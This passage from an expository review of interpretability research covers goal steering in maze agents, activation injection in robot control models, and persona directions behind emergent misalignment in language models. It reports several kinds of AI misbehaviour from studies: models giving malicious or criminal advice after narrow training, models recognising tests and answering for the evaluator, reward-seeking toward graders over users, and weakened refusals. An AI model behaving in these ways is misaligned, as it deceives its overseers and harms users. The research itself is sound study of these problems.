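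An experiment in a University of Cape Town master's thesis, summarised in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, comes closer to changing the goal. The agent had learned to collect a blue key, then a green key, then a red key and finally a gem. In a test maze where it could reach all four directly, it went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every unit in one layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time, and it still navigated competently. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52% of the time.

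In this network, the same channels responded to all four objects, with different average levels of activity, whereas the maze solver had separate channels for the cheese. The agent's target could therefore change without the network having a separate part for each one, and removing a channel would be a poor way to find out how the agent chose its target.

The thesis suggests that the added activity imitates a later stage of the game, when the agent has already collected the blue key. If so, the agent may be following its usual order from a mistaken starting point, which would be a change of belief more than of goal. The switch to the red key is harder to explain this way. The added activity also pushes the network outside its normal range, so it may not work through the mechanism the network normally uses to choose a target.

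*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* examined an agent that played Craftax, a survival game that involves gathering resources and making tools. Its goals were harder to find. Probes for its current goal were accurate, but they were equally accurate when given only the raw observation. Using the probes to steer the agent failed, but transplanting weights worked. A copy was trained on a new reward, such as one for hunting cows, and between 500 and 50,000 of its 5 million weights were transplanted into the original, which then earned as much of the new reward as the copy. A higher score for hunting cows could reflect a stronger tendency to hunt or greater skill at it, so this result doesn't separate the two either.

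Training an agent on a new target does not necessarily erase the old one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, then trained most of them on another object. They tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects and gave each object a score for each agent. In 89.73% of the pairs left out when calculating the scores, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, unlike in Langosco's test with the yellow gem.

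Preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the new target did not have. This fits poorly with the idea of a goal slot that holds one target until training overwrites it. But this evidence from Brown and Young is behavioural, and a part that stored a mixture of preferences could produce the same results.

Arghal and colleagues used probes to decode a map from their language model's activity, which offers a more direct way to separate an agent's beliefs from its goal. A move that is wrong for the real grid but right for the decoded map suggests that the agent has a mistaken belief rather than a changed goal. The same comparison could help with the cheese vector, because a decoded map that no longer contained the cheese would support the blindness explanation. But the comparison depends on accurate probes. Arghal and colleagues' probes had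 an overall accuracy of 75% before the model reasoned about its move and 60% afterwards, so some apparent mistakes in the model's map may have been probe errors.

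## Robot control models: choosing the task and carrying out the movement

The maze solver was a single network, so researchers had to search it for anything that resembled a goal. Many robot control models are designed with one network that reads the camera images and an instruction such as "put the soup in the basket", and another that produces the arm's movements. These models therefore seem a good place to test whether goals and capabilities are separable.

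### From an instruction to a movement

Engineers call these systems vision-language-action models. Developers take a vision-language model, which has learned from pictures and text to connect words with the things they refer to, and train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Some designs add an action expert, a smaller network that converts the vision-language model's activity into motor commands. In π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, the action expert starts with 50 random commands and refines them in ten steps. Each command has seven numbers, for the hand's change in position, its rotation and the gripper.

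*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied π0.5 and four other vision-language-action models over more than 420,000 trials, nearly all in simulation. SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 also have a separate expert, while OpenVLA-OFT does everything in one network. X-VLA is between these two designs, with an encoder for the picture and instruction followed by a network that generates movements. The sixth model, ACT, takes no instructions and served as a control.

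Most of the trials used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. In its Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so the robot can identify its task only from the instruction. When Grant and colleagues removed the instruction, π0.5's success rate on this suite fell from 92.6% to 5.8%. On the Object suite, where the scene contains more clues to the task, it fell from 91.0% to 31.6%.

### Replaying one task during another

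Grant and colleagues used activation injection, a form of patching that lasts for a whole trial. They let the robot perform task A and recorded the expert's activity at every time step. They then put the robot in the scene for task B with B's instruction, and at each step overwrote the expert's activity with the recording:

h_B(t) ← h_A(t)

The rest of the network ran as usual, the arm moved, the cameras supplied a new picture, and the process repeated.

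When the last two of the expert's 18 layers in π0.5 were overwritten, the robot completed task B in only 2.6% of trials, and its movements followed task A in 99.6% of scored cases. Injecting random activity of the same size also disrupted task B, but the movements resembled task A more than task B only about half the time, as expected by chance. So the shift toward task A depends on what the injected activity contains.

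The method also worked on a real robot arm. Injecting activity from a block-stacking task made the arm stack blocks in all 26 trials, although the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. When the instruction was to stack blocks and the injected activity came from the toy task, the arm moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials. In the other 8, it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never did the wrong task in 49 trials.

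These results are less surprising than they look. After the expert's last layer, only a simple read-out remains, which converts the activity into commands. Overwriting that layer is therefore almost the same as playing back recorded commands. Grant and colleagues derive this in an appendix. If *a*<sub>A</sub> is the command recorded during task A, and *ε*<sub>A</sub> and *ε*<sub>B</sub> are the random numbers from which the expert started in each run, the injected robot produces

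a = a<sub>A</sub> + (ε<sub>B</sub> − ε<sub>A</sub>)

The commands matched exactly when the random numbers were the same. The 99.6% figure mostly confirms that the expert's final layers determine the movement, which the design already guarantees.

### What the override rate counts

Grant and colleagues call the share of cases that follow task A the override rate. To calculate it, they compare the injected movement *m* with the movements recorded in both tasks:

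Δ = cos(m, a<sub>A</sub>) − cos(m, a<sub>B</sub>)

The cosine is 1 for movements in the same direction, 0 for movements at right angles and −1 for movements in opposite directions. They treat cases with Δ between −0.05 and 0.05 as near-ties and exclude them from the main rate, which is the share of the remaining cases in which Δ is positive. They also report how often Δ is positive when near-ties are included.

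| Model | Near-ties excluded | Near-ties included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Excluding near-ties hardly matters for π0.5, where they made up only 0.3% of steps. In X-VLA they made up 60%, so the 99.8% figure describes less than half of the data. The two figures for GR00T are not comparable, because the lower one is based on hand velocity instead of motor commands. Only 5.6% of cases were near-ties on that measure, so the change of measure must explain most of the drop. ACT, the language-free control, adds little because injection had no effect on its commands.

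The override rate can also be high even when the robot doesn't copy task A closely. In a smaller experiment with π0.5, fully injected movements had an average cosine of 0.55 with task A, whereas the untouched robot's movements had a cosine of 0.90 with its own task. When Grant and colleagues compared the shapes of whole paths, 87% of 338 trials were closer to task A.

### Misdirected or stalled

SmolVLA's 52.1% override rate is the average of two results. Injecting task A's activity into the expert gave an override rate of 78.6%, and the arm reached for the wrong places. Injecting it into the vision-language network gave a rate of 25.6%, and the arm mostly stalled until time ran out. Grant and colleagues conclude that the vision-language network chooses the task and the expert carries out the movement.

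Someone who saw only the robot might conclude the opposite, because an arm that reaches for another task's object seems to have a new goal, while one that stalls seems to have lost an ability. A stalled arm is weak evidence about task choice in any case, since it isn't visibly carrying out any task. SmolVLA's lower rate may also be partly due to the method, because the injection replaced only part of what each layer contributed in this model but replaced the layer's whole output in the others.

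A different experiment gives better evidence about task choice. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. At the positions of the instruction's words, they then added to the vision-language network's activity the difference between its usual activity with the real instruction and with the filler. The table shows how often the robot completed the intended task.

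| Model | Real instruction | Filler | Filler plus edit | Filler plus random edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 93% | 8% | 75% | 4% |
| SmolVLA | 92% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| X-VLA | 96% | 2% | 56% | 3% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 91% | 3% | 93% | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 20% | 27% | 20% |

The edit restored task choice in four of the five models, and the robot still had the skill to finish the task. In π0.5, adding a single direction at an early layer was enough to restore it. The edit had no effect on OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language pathway.

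It is less clear that the edit inserted a goal. In π0.5, it worked at layers 2 and 5 but had no effect at layers 9 and 13 in a pilot. In early layers, the activity at the instruction's word positions is still close to the words themselves, so the edit may just restore the instruction. Grant and colleagues also did not test whether the edit could override a different instruction.

Grant and colleagues also looked for a goal inside π0.5's expert. In the last layer, they identified the 20 of its 1,024 dimensions that best distinguished four tasks, and replaced their values with values from another task. The robot carried on with its original task, succeeding every time on three pairs of tasks and 67% of the time on a fourth. This suggests that the movement doesn't depend much on those dimensions, and they didn't control the robot's goal either. Replacing 15 dimensions related to movement had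 similarly little effect. Changing 2% of the layer may be too small an intervention to matter. Grant and colleagues accept that the result does not show control over task choice.

### How close this comes to a double dissociation

Besides inserting activity, Grant and colleagues made lesions by removing individual features from each side of SmolVLA. They found these features with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that describe a layer's activity as a mixture of a few features out of thousands. For each side, they measured the average change in success rate, in percentage points.

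| Features removed from | Goal suite | Spatial suite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision-language network | −10.7 | −8.5 |
| Expert | −4.7 | −17.7 |

This is a cross-over, and it fits the proposed division. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out that the tasks in the Spatial suite all have the same goal and differ only in where the objects start, so the instruction is redundant.

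But the cross-over is weak. Removing vision-language features lowered success on both suites by similar amounts, so it impaired movement too. On the other two suites, it raised success by about 6 points, which suggests that differences of this size may be noise.

The rest of the evidence comes from different models. In SmolVLA, the positions of the robot and objects were much easier to decode from the expert than from the vision-language network. In π0.5, the task was easier to decode from the vision-language network, with an accuracy of 76.4% against 62.6% for the expert. Those figures compare the vision-language network's best layer with the expert's last layer, and the gap between their last layers is only about 6 points. Combining the SmolVLA and π0.5 results has the same weakness as pairing the cheese vector with the buzzsaw edit, because nobody has clearly shown both halves of the dissociation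 in one network.

Designers also built the separation into the model. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that the expert receives the images and the instruction only through the vision-language network, so an edit to that network would almost certainly affect which task the robot does. In the reading network, by contrast, the separation came from training, which made the clean-up loop more important for concrete words.

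A model's design seems to determine the results. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) stopped the part of each model that generates actions from reading the instruction directly. π0.5 still succeeded on 96% to 99% of trials in three LIBERO suites, though its success rate on longer tasks fell from 93.5% to 39%. OpenVLA, which has no separate expert, failed every time. A robot can still be skilful without a separate expert. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that a model without one succeeded on 88.0% of trials, compared with 78.4% for a similar model that had one.

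The word "goal" is also limited in these studies to the task in the current instruction, which the next instruction replaces. A lasting aim would influence how the robot responded to successive instructions. In π0.5, even the current instruction seems to work more like a cue that sets off a familiar movement than a description of what someone wants. When Grant and colleagues told the model not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials.

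### Where the model works out the place

Grant and colleagues say that the expert holds the coordinates and the vision-language network holds the goal. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) places the division elsewhere, using more than 775,000 patches on π0.5 and two other models.

Suppose a robot has to pick up an apple on its left, with a banana on its right. The experimenter patches in activity from a run in which the objects were swapped and the instruction was to pick up the banana, so the target was on the left in both runs. If the patched activity encodes the target's identity, the arm should go right, to the banana. If it encodes the target's location, the arm should still go left.

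When the experimenters patched what the expert receives from the vision-language network, the arm still went left, and its path moved at most 2.2% of the way towards the alternative. The same kind of patch had large effects when the two targets were in different places. But patching the early activity for the word "apple" or "banana" could send the arm to the other object. The vision-language network therefore seems to combine the object's name with the scene and pass a location to the expert. Since this happens inside one of the two networks, the designers' division between them doesn't separate choosing a target from locating it. These tests covered only the start of each trial, with 13 pairs of objects in two positions.

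Wulff and Cangelosi patched activity inside the experts of π0.5 and a newer version of GR00T, and found that both experts responded strongly to changes in direction words such as "left", so the expert isn't purely motor either.

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, tested whether injection on the vision-language side always stalls a robot. They replaced everything π0.5's expert reads from the vision-language network with activity computed from another task's instruction and opening scene. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, but in none of 200 control trials. With the newer GR00T, this happened in 121 of 200 trials. The stalling in SmolVLA may therefore be specific to that model or to how Grant and colleagues injected the activity. Neither π0.5 nor GR00T ever completed the injected task, perhaps because the injection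 also cut the expert off from the live camera images.

### Reaching for where the object used to be

The skill of these robots is narrower than you would expect from their scores. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that success rates above 90% largely reflect memorised behaviour. Grant and colleagues report that π0.5's success rate falls from 92–98% to 8–38% when LIBERO-PRO's tests change the objects' positions.

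Grant and colleagues think the expert stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. On the real arm, they moved the target object 10–15 cm from its position during recording and injected the recorded activity. The arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing its gripper on nothing. Without injection, the robot reached the object in its new position. Playing back recorded commands would also send the arm to the old position, so this result is weak evidence of how the robot normally moves.

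Chen and colleagues describe π0.5's normal behaviour more precisely. It could follow an object that they had shifted by 10 cm. But when they swapped two objects, it often went to the requested object's old place and picked up whatever was there. If they then shifted that wrong object slightly, the arm followed it. The robot can use sight to adjust a familiar movement, but it often doesn't use sight to choose where to go.

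Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, found two routes behind this failure in π0.5. In one, the instruction influences how the network processes the image, which helps the network find the named object. In the other, the part that generates movements receives the instruction directly, which tends to send the arm to the object's usual place. The researchers blocked each route separately and tested the robot on objects they had moved.

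| Route blocked | Reached the moved object, out of 200 trials |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

These lesions resemble those that shifted rats between goal-directed and habitual pressing. Blocking the route through the image stopped the robot from reaching the object in its new place, while blocking the direct route weakened its habit of going to the old place. As with the rats, the lesions could have changed the balance between two ways of controlling an action, so the results don't show that a goal is separate from a capability.

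These results do show how easily a researcher could misjudge a part from an ablation study. In familiar scenes, the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, because both routes lead the robot to the same place when the object hasn't moved. A researcher who tested only those scenes would wrongly conclude that the direct route did almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened the useful route and suppressed the other without retraining the model. If *v* is the model's normal output as it refines a movement, *v*<sub>g</sub> the change in *v* due to the route through the image and *v*<sub>d</sub> the change due to the direct route, they used

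v′ = v + 5v<sub>g</sub> − v<sub>d</sub>

This raised success with moved objects in the Object suite from 16.6% to 40.8%. Some of the original failures therefore happened because the robot headed for the wrong place, even though it could pick up the object in its new position.

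## Language models: removing a disposition and removing an ability

The robots' goals lasted only until the next instruction. Language models also have dispositions that persist across conversations, such as flattering users, making up facts or giving harmful advice. These are closer to lasting aims than instructions are. Researchers have found internal directions for several dispositions and removed them, and others have removed abilities such as telling a coherent story.

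### A feature for a toxic persona

Training a language model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may recommend crimes when someone asks how to make money quickly. Emergent misalignment suits ablation studies because researchers can compare the same model before and after the disposition appears.

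In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied emergent misalignment in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, as Grant and colleagues did with robots, to describe the activity of the model's middle layer in terms of 2.1 million features. They then trained copies of the model on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and ranked the features by how much their activity rose after this training. They tested the top 1,000 by adding each feature's direction to the original model's activity, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

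The strongest of the ten responds to text by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the misaligned copies. They chose the features partly for the effect they then reported, which weakens any conclusion about structure, but a randomly chosen feature would be unlikely to work in so many copies trained on different data. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature to an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and the same method brought the rate of misaligned answers in misaligned models almost back to its original level.

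To protect the model's abilities, Wang and colleagues limited the strength of each intervention so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent. This makes it unlikely that the misaligned copies stopped giving malicious answers only because they could no longer write sentences. But a coherent answer can still be wrong, so the limit is a weak check on ability.

They also found that the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it state more falsehoods, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire could. A sarcastic character states falsehoods on purpose, so the model may have known the right answers and, by Harding and Sharadin's definition, kept the capability. The difference between the features therefore does not show that one controls a disposition and the other the ability to answer accurately.

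### Whether misaligned models share one direction

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues used a simpler method to find a direction for misalignment, subtracting a model's average activity on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. As Wang and colleagues recount, ablating this direction made many different misaligned models more aligned. Directions from models trained on different data were similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. These results suggested that misalignment in general might depend on one small part of a model.

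In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the similarity between directions depends on the training data. In the 32-billion-weight model Olmo, the directions from copies trained on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77. For medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04, so those two directions were almost at right angles. Li and colleagues then removed each of those two directions from the medical copy.

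| Direction removed from the medical copy | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code copy's | 15.28% |

The assumption of universality can fail even between models that started from the same weights, as these two copies did. The increase to 15.28% is harder to explain, because removing a direction at right angles to the model's own should have left its misalignment roughly unchanged. The removed direction may have carried something that suppressed misalignment, or the disturbance itself may have increased it. Removing random directions of the same size would help to distinguish these explanations.

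Li and colleagues also found that the model's answers tended to be less malicious on prompts farther from the training data. They measured this distance for 822 test prompts in the original model's activation space. Across 12 combinations of model and data, distance and maliciousness had an average rank correlation of −0.73. The relationship is probably weaker for single prompts, because they grouped up to 20 prompts together and used the layer with the best correlation.

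A system whose goal was to cause harm would presumably pursue it wherever it had the chance. A tendency that fades as prompts become less like the training examples looks more like a habit that has spread to similar situations. This is a reason to be careful about saying that the ablation removed a malicious goal.

### Being a reckless adviser and playing one

If a language model's disposition to give reckless advice is separate from its ability to imitate a reckless adviser, a lesion should be able to remove the disposition and leave the ability intact. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 14 billion weights.

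Nadaf first looked for directions that represent who is speaking. The model read the same response twice, once after a description of a dangerously reckless speaker and once after a description of a cautious one. Since the response was identical, the difference in the model's activity came from the description. Nadaf extracted four directions this way for each of four subjects, and the four sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random sets would.

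Removing these directions throughout training on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But when Nadaf trained the model normally and removed the directions only while it was answering, misalignment fell by only 36%. The directions seem to matter more for acquiring the disposition than for expressing it, much as the prelimbic cortex seems to matter while rats acquire goal-directed pressing.

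The lesion was not selective, though. Nadaf had decided in advance that the model's learning of the narrow behaviour in its training data should fall by no more than 5 percentage points, but its score for giving the bad advice it had trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. The two measurements aren't independent, because both depend on the same judge's ratings of how aligned the answers are, so an intervention that improves every answer will lower both.

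In a more direct test, Nadaf removed from the model what seemed specific to the misaligned disposition, then compared the fall in misalignment with the fall in the ability to portray a bad author on request. The standardised difference was −0.23, meaning the ability fell slightly more, but this could easily be due to chance. Nadaf describes this as the least sensitive of three tests.

Nadaf found similar evidence by stopping the training from changing the weights along certain shared directions. This restriction slightly reduced the model's preference for misaligned answers, but it also reduced a measure of the ability to portray a capable bad author from 9.31 to 3.50. The same restriction on random directions left that measure at 9.56. In this model, the disposition and the related ability probably depend on many of the same mechanisms. A test of arithmetic or general knowledge might not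 have revealed this, because the damaged ability was so closely related to the disposition Nadaf was trying to prevent.

### What an unchanged exam score can hide

Many studies of dispositions check for lost abilities with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. An unchanged score is reassuring, but the exam may miss several kinds of damage.

Persona vectors, developed at Anthropic by Chen, Arditi and colleagues in 2025, are directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and hallucination (making up facts). To limit a trait, a developer can subtract its vector while the model is writing, or add the vector during further training and remove it afterwards. In the second method, the vector already supplies the trait, so training is less likely to build it into the weights. Chen and Arditi recommended this preventative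 method because it preserved MMLU scores.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether preventative steering also preserved a different disposition, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They trained three models on data that encourages hallucination, adding the hallucination vector at various strengths. The table compares training without the vector and training with it at full strength.

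| Model | Harmful requests obeyed, without vector | Harmful requests obeyed, with vector | Hallucination score, with vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

The vector changed refusal far more than hallucination, its intended target, while MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points across the strengths tested. The side effect on refusal was welcome here, but with the sycophancy vector, the Llama model obeyed more harmful requests on one test (11.9% instead of 8.2%) and fewer on another. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences like these may be noise. Tang and colleagues also suspect that the hallucination data weakened refusal and that the vector mostly prevented this. Even so, tests of only hallucination and MMLU would not have shown the largest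 change.

A score can also stay the same because the intervention was barely active during the test. *PERSONA* (2026) describes a method that sets how strongly to adjust a model's personality for each prompt, and reports that MMLU scores stayed the same or rose slightly. But on MMLU questions the method set the adjustments close to zero. The result shows that the method can leave the model nearly unchanged when no adjustment is needed, but it is little evidence of how the personality vectors would affect the model's knowledge at full strength.

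Small tests can also miss a loss of ability. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports reducing sycophancy with vectors for general roles such as a sceptic or a judge. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors on 16 factual questions. If the questions were independent trials, a model with a 17% chance of a new error on each would still have about a 5% chance of making none. The paper states that the effect on general ability remains untested.

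Even on a large exam, the overall score can hide changes in individual answers, since gains may cancel losses. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and after a lesion it gets 60 of those wrong and 55 of the others right. Its score falls by only half a percentage point, although 115 answers have changed.

The lesion may also weaken an answer without changing it. Suppose an intact model gives the correct option a probability of 90%, but after the lesion gives it 40% and the other three options 20% each. The model still picks the correct answer, just as Bullinaria's networks stayed correct until their totals fell below a threshold. Reporting the probability of the correct answer along with the score would reveal this damage.

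### Claims to have a mind

Researchers have suppressed safety behaviour in language models with only small losses on ability tests. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked what else changes when the effects of safety training are weakened. Developers often train models not to claim that they are conscious, and this training might also affect theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In people, attributing consciousness to oneself seems closely related to theory of mind, since theory of mind also includes understanding one's own mental states.

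In three models, weakening the effects of safety training made the models attribute more of a mind to themselves. On a scale from 0 to 10, their ratings of their own consciousness rose by 2.10 points and their ratings of chatbots in general by 2.28. They also attributed more of a mind to animals, robots and natural things such as the ocean, so the change was not limited to claims about themselves. Scores on three theory-of-mind tests and MMLU did not change significantly.

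A statistically non-significant change in scores does not show that the ability was unharmed. On HI-ToM, one of the theory-of-mind tests, scores fell by 4.17 percentage points (p = 0.063), which implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly an 8.6-point loss to a 0.2-point gain. A later study, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), gives better evidence that the ability was unharmed. It found a change of +0.17 points on the same test (p = 0.866), which implies an interval of about 2 points either way. Self-attributed mind rose from 2.17 to 4.77.

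This is a single dissociation between something models tend to say and something they can do. A double dissociation would also require a lesion that damages theory of mind and leaves self-attribution unchanged. Without that, the result might only mean that theory of mind is more robust than the tendency to deny having a mind, which models learn late in training from relatively few examples.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, give reasons to doubt that safety behaviour depends on parts of a model used only for safety. They studied five models and asked whether safety training changes a model's weights in directions that matter only for safety. If it did, developers might be able to filter out harmful changes during later training.

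To test this, they trained models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the main directions of the earlier safety training. This reduced both harmfulness and maths accuracy. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at about the same rate, but maths accuracy less sharply. The safety-training directions seemed to matter for learning in general. Harmful and helpful prompts also produced overlapping patterns of activity.

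These results are compatible with the small losses on ability tests, because two sets of directions can overlap heavily and still differ in one direction that matters for a particular behaviour. But a lesion that removes a disposition with little loss of ability would not show that everything the model learned about safety is in one removable place. A part may matter more for one function without being dedicated to it, as with the clean-up loop in the reading network.

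### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Removing an ability would supply the other half of a double dissociation. Some research on removing abilities borrows directly from neuropsychology. Neuropsychologists have long contrasted Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and its grammar breaks down, with Wernicke's aphasia, in which speech is fluent but often makes little sense.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to produce both in 11 language models. The researchers asked each model to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia doing the same tasks. They also trained it to recognise "model scrambles", the repetitive or garbled output that damaged language models often produce and people don't.

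The researchers then disabled a model's attention heads one at a time and ranked them by how much the result resembled the target, which was Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia or aphasia of any type. They disabled heads cumulatively in that order until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50%, then restored any heads that the effect did not require. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the answers from seven of the models.

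The lesions behind these deficits overlapped, although the deficits look distinct. When the Broca and Wernicke lesions for the same model and task were compared, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion were also in the larger one. Overall, the lesions shared about three times as many heads as chance would predict. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too (median rank correlation 0.93).

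The deficits also changed with new prompts. The damaged models still had trouble with language, but they showed the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. We would expect this if the search had found heads that happened to produce the right kind of error in one story. Although the lesions are good evidence that the heads contribute to language, they are poor evidence that a model has one part for grammar and another for meaning.

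Adding a direction to the activity of an intact model worked better than lesions. To find the direction, the researchers took the model's average activity while reading transcripts of people with one type of aphasia and subtracted its average while reading those of healthy speakers. In seven models, the classifier identified the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts when the direction was added, compared with 1 of 139 for the lesions.

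The Broca and Wernicke directions were still very similar, with median cosines between 0.79 and 0.90. But when the researchers removed the part of the Wernicke direction shared with aphasia in general, the small remainder was enough to produce Wernicke-like speech in every model on both tasks. The two types therefore did differ, although the part they shared was much larger. This fits Chater's argument about tiny unshared components well.

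The lesions harmed more than language. On two MMLU subjects, the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct answer fell by a median of 0.89. A drop of that size multiplies the probability by about 0.41, for example from 90% to 37%. A model could still choose the correct option after such a drop.

Earlier researchers disagreed about how closely the errors of damaged models resemble those of patients. Yang and colleagues damaged a model and reproduced the errors that individual patients made when naming pictures. Damage to the early layers stopped the model from responding, damage to the middle layers produced words with the wrong meaning, and damage to the late layers produced made-up words. Roll and colleagues concluded that the errors of damaged language models do not really resemble those of aphasia. Both could be right, since naming a picture gives a model fewer ways to fail than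 free conversation does.

Like the work of Han and colleagues on language and reasoning, these experiments mainly compare one ability with another. They can't show whether a model that has lost its grammar still has the same dispositions. To find out, a researcher could give the model choices that require little language, such as picking between a flattering answer and an honest one. The researcher would first have to check that the damaged model could still understand both options.

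### Self-repair

An ability may survive a lesion because the removed part didn't contribute to it, or because later components compensated for the loss. Ahmad and colleagues attribute much of this compensation, called self-repair, to later components that normally counteract the removed part's signal and no longer have it to counteract. A later component may also be a backup that does little in the intact model and becomes active when the usual signal is missing.

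To measure compensation, a researcher can ablate a component twice. The first time, they hold all the later components at their normal activity, which gives the direct effect of the loss. The second time, they let the later components respond, which gives the total effect. Then

share compensated = 1 − (total effect / direct effect)

Suppose ablating a component lowers the correct answer's score by 5 when later components can't respond, but by only 2 when they can. The later components have then compensated for 60% of the loss.

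A backup conflicts with subtractivity because it contributes something in the damaged model that it didn't contribute before, even though the capacity was already there. A researcher who attributed the remaining performance to the intact model's usual mechanism would therefore be wrong.

Self-repair could also create a false dissociation between a disposition and an ability. Suppose one component adds 5 to a measure of flattery and 5 to a measure of arithmetic, and the model has a backup that restores 4 of the arithmetic when the component is removed. Ablating the component would then lower flattery by 5 and arithmetic by only 1, so the component would seem specific to flattery although it contributed equally to both. Training might well produce such backups, since a model benefits from having more than one way to do arithmetic. Comparing the component's direct effects on the two measures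 would reveal the mistake.

A disposition can return after a lesion because the lesion missed it, rather than because it repaired itself. Nadaf tried to remove the persona directions from the weights of a misaligned model after training. When Nadaf looked for the directions again, about 97% of what was found lay inside the space that the edit should have cleared. Misalignment also returned at the same strength of intervention as in the unedited model. These results resemble regrowth, but Nadaf found that the edited weights had almost no connection with the misalignment in the first place.

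Further training can also bring a disposition back. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that blocking a set of features during training prevented emergent misalignment at first, but the misalignment returned with longer training. A new search of the same layer found features that steered misalignment less strongly than the original set had (14% against 24%), and blocking a larger set reduced the misalignment further. This suggests that the longer training produced the same behaviour in another way. This differs from self-repair, which happens within a single run of the model and changes no weights. Someone who tested the model only after the shorter training would have concluded that the blocked features were indispensable to the misalignment.

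### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested what models aim at without removing anything from them. During reinforcement learning, a grader, often a program, scores the model's outputs. The model might learn to do what users and developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Models with these two aims behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want, like the agents that could have been seeking either the coin or the right-hand end of the level.

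Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers one way of writing a list in Python, called a comprehension, and users prefer a longer way, called a for-loop. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do ordinary programming tasks. If *R* is the share of programs that use comprehensions,

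gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader, and a negative gap means it favors users. The models can write both kinds of list, so a lack of skill can't explain a gap.

The documents have to cover both parties' preferences. In early experiments they covered only one party's, and the models often guessed that everyone else shared them. A model that learned that the grader liked comprehensions might then write them to please users. Højmark and colleagues used training because when they stated the preferences in the prompt, some models recognised a test and chose whatever they thought the evaluator wanted to see.

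The method resembles the tests on rats, especially contingency degradation, which changed the effect of pressing the lever. The grader's approval may have the same value for the model as before, but a different action now leads to it. A model that wrote comprehensions out of habit would write them in both conditions.

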